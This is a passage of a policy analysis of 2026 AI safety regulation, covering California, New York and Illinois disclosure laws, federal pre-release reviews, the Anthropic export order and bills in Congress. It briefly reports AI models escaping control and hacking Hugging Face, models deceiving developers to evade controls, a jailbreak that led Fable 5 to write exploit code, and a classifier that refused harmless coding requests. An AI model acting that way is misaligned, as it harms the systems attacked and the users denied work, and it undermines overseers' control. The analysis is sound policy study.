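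They differ more on the companies that adapt models. In the game, a well-chosen floor for the farm-supply company raises safety and can raise profits, so there is little reason to exempt it. Williams and colleagues want to exempt most such companies because there are so many of them and regulation would burden the small ones. The game leaves out the cost of inspecting thousands of companies and the fixed cost to a small firm of proving compliance. Its case for regulating both the developer and the company that adapts its model is therefore strongest where a few large firms adapt powerful models, and weak for the farm-supply company with its 10 million tokens of manuals.

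The duty on the original developer also differs between the papers. In the game, Tarn only has to make its model safer before passing it on. Williams and colleagues also want Tarn to limit what customers can do to the model afterwards. The game can't be used to evaluate such limits, because its customers never make the model less safe. It also doesn't cover people who fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, since they are not trying to sell a safe product.

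Voluntary guidance would achieve little in the game, because the companies already know that they would both gain from more safety work and still don't do it. Real companies know less, so guidance could help them more. The farm-supply company may not know that fine-tuning on pesticide manuals can weaken refusals, and a short official guide could recommend retesting the model. But guidance gives Tarn no reason to spend money on safety when another company will do the work.

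In the EU, the backfiring effect seems most relevant to models below the threshold for systemic risk, whose makers do not have the safety duties of Article 55. If another company uses such a model to build a system for screening job applicants, most of the safety duties will fall on that company once the high-risk rules apply. Laufer advises EU regulators to ask how a requirement for one company will affect the others in the chain. Here, that means checking whether model makers do less testing for bias or errors once their customers have to do it.

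## The disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois

The EU requires makers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce the risks they find. California, New York and Illinois require less of large developers, who mainly have to publish their own safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents. California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, and the fight over it shaped all three laws.

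### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Myrow (2024) explained for NPR in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models* that a duty to test was central to the bill.

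A developer would have had four main duties:

1. Before training, it had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
3. It had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.
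4. From January 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, could demand the unredacted report, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex.

"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, in which a court asks what a careful person would have done. A developer could therefore run every test in its protocol and still break the law if a careful developer would have tested more or added better safeguards. The protocol also had to address changes to the model after training, including the possibility that someone would fine-tune away the model's refusals.

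Wiener argued that the leading companies had already promised to run such tests and that the bill would require them to keep that promise. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to handle the matter. Supporters of open-weight models feared that developers would be held responsible for modifications they could not control. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill, as Pho (2026) notes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

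Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. He also wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the veto message quoted in the California Assembly's analysis of the later bill. Despite his first objection, the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

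### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims. Wiener rebuilt another bill, SB 53, around the report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

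Some of SB 53's duties apply to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heavier ones apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Tarn's model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for the EU's strictest category but too little for SB 53 to apply to the company. Suppose that Tarn trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $600 million a year.

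Tarn must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its weights, uses outside evaluators and manages models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or violent crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Tarn must review the framework every year.

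When Tarn releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the report's contents, which include the model's capabilities and intended uses, risk assessment results, any outside evaluations, and safeguards. Tarn must disclose how much outsiders were involved but does not have to involve any. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of risks from its internal use of models.

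**Incident reports.** Tarn has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report includes the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

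**Whistleblowers.** California's law protects employees who report a violation or a serious danger to public safety, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. But it covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing this group. A salesperson at Tarn who came across the nerve-agent results would have to rely on other employment law.

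Only the Attorney General can enforce the duties on developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.17% of Tarn's annual revenue, while the EU could fine it 3%.

### A standard the company writes itself

SB 53 gets its force from a requirement that large developers "write, implement, comply with" their frameworks, in the words of the California Legislature's floor analysis. The law does not specify which tests Tarn must run or what result would be acceptable.

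Suppose Tarn promises in its framework to test each new model with 200 nerve-agent requests and not to release any that gives usable help with more than 10. If Tarn then releases a model that helps with 30, it breaks the law. The same release would be lawful if the framework had set the limit at 40. Tarn can raise the limit to 40 as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

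Tarn can't lie about whether it follows its framework. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes a ban on materially false or misleading statements about this, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban gives regulators a definite rule to enforce, but a vague promise is much harder to break than a precise one, so a company that commits to a threshold of 10 failures in 200 takes on more legal risk than a competitor that promises "appropriate testing".

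### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended act follows California's model. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

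| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published framework and release report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
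| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Sources disagree about when New York's law takes effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* gives 19 March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed the original text. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* gives January 2027. The later date appears to be right, because the amended act replaced the version with the 90-day wait. *Most States Are Regulating AI* also describes annual audits in New York, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California. New York's own addition is an office to oversee developers.

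The Illinois audit requirement is the biggest difference among the three laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a move from self-reporting by companies to independent verification. According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

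But the auditor checks whether Tarn complied with its own framework. If the framework allows 40 failures and the model fails 30 times, an honest auditor will confirm that Tarn complied. The audit should catch a company that skips tests or misreports them, but it does much less about a company that carefully follows a weak plan. Audits might still make companies less comfortable with vague frameworks, since the auditor will have to ask what "appropriate testing" means before signing off.

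Developers that work nationally will probably follow the strictest version of each duty. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a de facto national standard if there is no federal one. Bills in Congress would make testing compulsory.

### The first year in California

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the Office of Emergency Services will not publish anonymised totals until 2027, and individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

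The reporting threshold is high. Pho reports that the state considered the year's best-known incident, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, to fall below it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) helps to explain why. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

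A model that hacks another company without hurting anyone can therefore fall outside the law. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. It might well have helped, since it would have required safeguards as well as reports. But nobody can know whether it would have made OpenAI's tests safer.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also found it too weak and asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

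Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The suit alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). If the hack did not have to be reported, Bonta would struggle to punish OpenAI under SB 53 for failing to report it. He could still argue that the company departed from its framework, or rely on other laws.

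### How the state can check

Under SB 53, officials receive a company's own account of its tests but have no right to run tests themselves. An official at the Office of Emergency Services can read that Tarn's model failed 30 times in 200. To find out whether Tarn chose easy requests, or stopped testing once it had a good result, the official needs an employee who speaks up, an outside evaluator or an investigation by the Attorney General.

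The main study of this problem is *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). They conclude that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI. They think much depends on the state's early choices, such as how detailed it expects frameworks to be, which companies it covers and how officials sort through incident reports. An evaluator can repeat Tarn's tests for chemical risks if its framework describes the requests, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities and the pass mark, but has nothing to verify if the framework says only that Tarn runs such tests.

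In September 2026 Newsom signed two California bills on AI evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes both, along with the conflicts of interest that arise when evaluators work for the companies they examine. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 813, verification organisations can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements. Such an organisation could tell the public that Tarn's limit of 40 was too loose, which the annual audit in Illinois is not designed to do.

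People change jobs quickly in this small field. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. These moves spread expertise but make strict independence harder to arrange.

### Evidence for later rules, or self-regulation

Singer and colleagues defend the disclosure laws because disclosure lets lawmakers gather evidence before they set requirements. If lawmakers act too early, they may write poor methods into law, and if they wait for proof, people may get hurt. By comparing companies' frameworks, officials can see which tests have become common and which companies omit them, and can later make the best practices mandatory. SB 53 provides for such changes by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year.

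A more modest argument for SB 53 is that it makes companies' existing promises harder to drop. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* observes that much of the law codifies what the large companies already claim to do. A company can easily abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor is about to release a better model, but once SB 53 applies, it has to follow the promise or revise it in public.

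Critics reply that a company should not set the standard by which the state judges it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Even the committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025) calls SB 53 "very light-touch". Developers also have an incentive to promise less, because doing so lowers their legal risk. Publicity may encourage them to promise more, but only if customers, investors or journalists read the frameworks and care about what they find.

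The first year also weakened the case for disclosure as a source of evidence. Lawmakers learned about the escaped models mainly because the companies chose to tell the public. A wider definition of an incident would fix this gap in reporting without changing the laws' basic design. It is harder to fix the problem that companies choose their own pass marks, because reporting a lenient limit doesn't make it stricter. Disclosure seems a sensible first step while nobody knows the right test, but a poor substitute for a rule once people broadly agree on one.

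### Auditors inside the companies

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, that would go well beyond disclosure. Her summary of the ASSURE Act (2026), as the bill is also known, argues that public accountability cannot depend on companies' willingness to share information. The bill would make several changes to SB 53:

- Frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release.
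- Evaluators assigned by the state would work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development.
- Reportable incidents would include the kind of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. The deadline would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

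The bill would also lower the size threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the full text. It would then cover Tarn's original model. Tarn's research spending would determine whether it also got an embedded evaluator.

Under the Illinois law, an auditor visits once a year and checks records. An evaluator embedded at Tarn could watch the nerve-agent tests, ask why the team had chosen those 200 requests and learn about the 30 failures before release. Because the state would assign the evaluator, Tarn could not choose a lenient one. Evaluators who spend years inside a company could still come to share its views, so the state would probably need to rotate them.

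The duty to assess a model before internal use would apply before release, when some of the 2026 escapes happened. But it is still a duty to follow a process, and Bauer-Kahan's summary describes orders for emergencies rather than a permit for every release.

Bonta's department is a co-sponsor of AB 1. Mowshowitz supports the bill, though he expects lawmakers to fix technical problems in it, and writes that it carries out recommendations from Newsom's administration. A companion bill, SB 27, would go further and limit how much computing power companies may devote to AI research and development. Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have both expressed support for new measures, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), but neither has yet had to decide whether to sign AB 1.

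## The US government's review of models before release in 2026

Federal officials test models themselves, often before their public release, while state officials in California, New York and Illinois mostly read companies' reports on their own tests. Participation in the federal tests is officially voluntary. But in June 2026 President Donald Trump's administration forced two Anthropic models offline and got OpenAI to hold back its next release. Since then, a developer with a very capable model has had good reason to get the government's agreement before releasing it.

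### From a reporting duty to testing agreements

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first federal duty in this area. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP and the results of their red-team tests. Developers did not need permission to release a model, even if its test results were bad. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

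The AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the Trump administration renamed the institute but let it continue testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with it in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements gave officials access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

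On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Developers often hand over versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can join in, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. These arrangements don't give CAISI the power to demand a model or stop a release.

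### The order of 2 June

Cybersecurity concerns prompted the push for something stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Officials then fought for weeks over how strict and compulsory a federal review should be. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed set the period at 30 days.

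The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review with four parts:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
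3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the trusted partners receive the model. The order sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does, so a developer that goes through the whole process could wait much longer than a month for public release.

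The benchmark also covers only one kind of danger, hacking. If the model made by Tarn, the fictional company, helped with 30 of 200 nerve-agent requests but was very bad at hacking, it would not be a covered frontier model, however much computation Tarn had used to train it. CAISI might still find the problem, but only if Tarn agreed to let it test the model.

Under Section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On the day of the signing, the law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the order gave the government no veto and left developers in control of their release dates. The firm also warned that the voluntary terms might end up in government contracts.

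That was a fair reading of the order, but the clause limits only what officials can do under that one section. The order's final section expressly preserves the powers that Congress has given them in other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department seems to have used one of those powers.

### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work.

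At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. The letter ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

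The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic explained the background at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code.

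If that is right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and outsiders had no government analysis to compare it with.

The government did not publish the order or name the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written shortly afterwards, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such "is-informed" letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never before used one against every foreigner in the world.

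The letter that ended the dispute supports this reading. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for exports of the two models, "including deemed export", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A deemed export happens when a company gives a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States, so the order could apply inside Anthropic's own offices. It is less clear how a power aimed at weapons of mass destruction applies to a model that finds software bugs.

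The department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter described by Fortune (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. In export control, diversion means technology reaching people who should not have it.

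By then, Anthropic had made two kinds of concession. First, it had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also made Fable 5 turn away more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. Second, the company had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick tied the end of the restrictions to promises of this sort.

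The sequence looks a little like Belfield's proposal for regulators to order more safeguards after a failed test, except that it began after release. Anthropic had already spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers, for thousands of hours in total. Taking part in these tests did not stop the government from recalling the model three days after launch.

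The order worked quickly because Anthropic hosts its models and could switch them off within hours. It would have achieved little against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks later, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The article describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had also spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

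OpenAI complied and opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. Axios wrote that the government had approved the participants, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which companies were taking part.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the post that announced the preview, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. In OpenAI's own tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version of the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack by itself, so it remained below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI accepted that such thresholds cannot capture every way people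 might use a model, and gave this as a reason for releasing the model in phases.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it the "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

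| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| What the government wanted | No access for any foreign national | A preview for approved partners only |
| Form | Commerce Department letter, probably under export-control law | Request from two White House offices |
| Reported concern | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Hacking ability like that of Mythos |
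| What came before the restriction ended | New classifier, CAISI tests, promises of cooperation | CAISI tests and meetings |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

The request to OpenAI had no reported legal basis, but a request does not need one. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market.

### A framework the public cannot read

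Under the June order, officials had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework for reviews. On 4 August Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to go over the draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would show the details only to selected companies that might take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI developers were unhappy about this.

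CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and it remained unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain's AISI, which depends on companies giving it access to their models.

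Outsiders know the outline of the review because the June order is public, but they don't know what score makes a model "covered", what a developer has to hand over, or what officials do when a test goes badly. Chinese developers, by contrast, can look up the pass marks. Suppose Tarn's next model is good at finding software flaws and nobody invited Tarn to the August meeting. Under the order, Tarn can ask the government whether the model is covered, but it can't check the answer or tell its customers how long a review might delay the launch.

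### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest argument that the government's review amounts to licensing. Adam Conner, who wrote both it and the Lawfare article, accepts that no single step created a licensing regime. But he thinks the steps together let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, OpenAI's consent meant little because the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

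*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, makes much the same argument. It argues that the June order set up a "de facto involuntary" approval regime, and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The White House has the stronger argument about formal law, because no rule made it illegal to release GPT-5.6 without permission. In practice, the consequences of refusing matter more, and they are unknown because no company has refused. For a developer whose revenue depends on its newest model, having that model offline for 18 days is a serious loss, and the next order could last longer.

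"Approval regime" reasonably describes the pressure on companies whose models are very good at hacking, but it is less convincing as a description of the whole industry. The evidence is two interventions in one month, before officials had finished the framework, and OpenAI called its concession a short-term step towards a repeatable process. Reviews may since have become more predictable if the finished framework has fixed criteria and time limits that officials respect, but outsiders cannot tell because of the secrecy.

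### Secrecy and speed against published rules

Officials have good reasons to keep some information secret. A published cyber benchmark would show attackers which skills the government looks for. Developers could also train their models on the questions, which is a weakness of China's question banks. The information that companies hand over needs protection too, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of model details and threat data could itself become a target.

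There is also a case for letting the government act quickly. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If a model available to that many people gave criminals a new way to hack hospitals or banks, an agency that had to hold hearings first would act too late. A short restricted release lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Even Conner thinks the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

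The government's improvised approach caused problems immediately. Anthropic objected that all safeguards in the industry have narrow bypasses like the one Amazon found, so recalling models over them would stop nearly every launch. Officials may not have meant to set that standard, but they published no other, so companies planning their next release had to guess what standard would apply.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Just Security found no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the company was a target. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the two have fought over the designation in court. Conner imagines a president who secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or who delays a release while a competitor his family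 has invested in goes ahead. He has no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders would be unable to tell.

Mistakes are also hard to correct. Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same things. An independent panel could probably have checked that claim in a few days, but the company had to negotiate instead. The June order does not help companies, since under its last section it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

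Most of the arguments for secrecy apply much more to the test questions than to the rest of the procedure. Exam boards keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus and the marking rules, and candidates can appeal. The government could similarly publish who decides, on what grounds and by what deadline, and where a company can take a complaint. Whether to publish the score that makes a model "covered" is harder to decide, because a developer that knows the score might aim just below it.

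The government can also act quickly in an emergency and be held accountable afterwards. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review, and possibly let Congress vote to overturn the decision. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a transparent and fair process.

One part of a published standard is already in draft. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. It would score each one on four points:

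- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first point, since older models gave the same help. Such a scale would be more useful to officials than asking only whether a bypass exists. But the companies are writing it themselves, and they would benefit if it made few bypasses look serious. CAISI or another public body would need to check both the criteria and the scores.

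### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump signed an agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The agreement does not include Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, or Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass in Fable 5.

The accord's four layers are controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promises "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. A committee of its board then reads the reports from both the internal and external auditors.

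Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company breaks no law by ignoring it. He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. The signatories left open the possibility of mandatory rules, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

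The accord came without dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
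| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

Oddly, companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. This could be good if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but auditors who help write a standard are less independent when they judge whether the company meets it.

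Stan points out that the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also doesn't specify who may serve as an auditor, how much of a model the auditor can examine, or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. The Illinois law does cover the auditor's financial independence and the publication of results.

If Tarn signed the accord, it would write its own internal standard for the audit. It could make that standard lenient and easy to meet, which is also the main weakness of the Illinois audit. The accord would give the government no right to read the auditor's report, but CAISI could still find the nerve-agent failures if Tarn let it test the model.

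## Three bills in Congress that would make testing compulsory

The September accord and the federal reviews are voluntary for companies, but three proposals in Congress would make testing a legal duty. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds a similar structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models.

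None of the three bills is law. Any that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help the bills' chances, since Maloy is the only Republican among the five lead sponsors. President Trump could still veto whatever passes.

### From one draft to three proposals

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published in June 2026. The draft also dealt with the workforce, education, research and international cooperation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet of significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In July the two representatives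 introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that this took only seven weeks.

Both versions would have overridden at least some state laws. Scott Peters, a Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, praised its uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the loss of state safeguards and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

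The argument over state law intensified after the summer's escapes. In a letter of 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. It also wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. The Senate negotiators' draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

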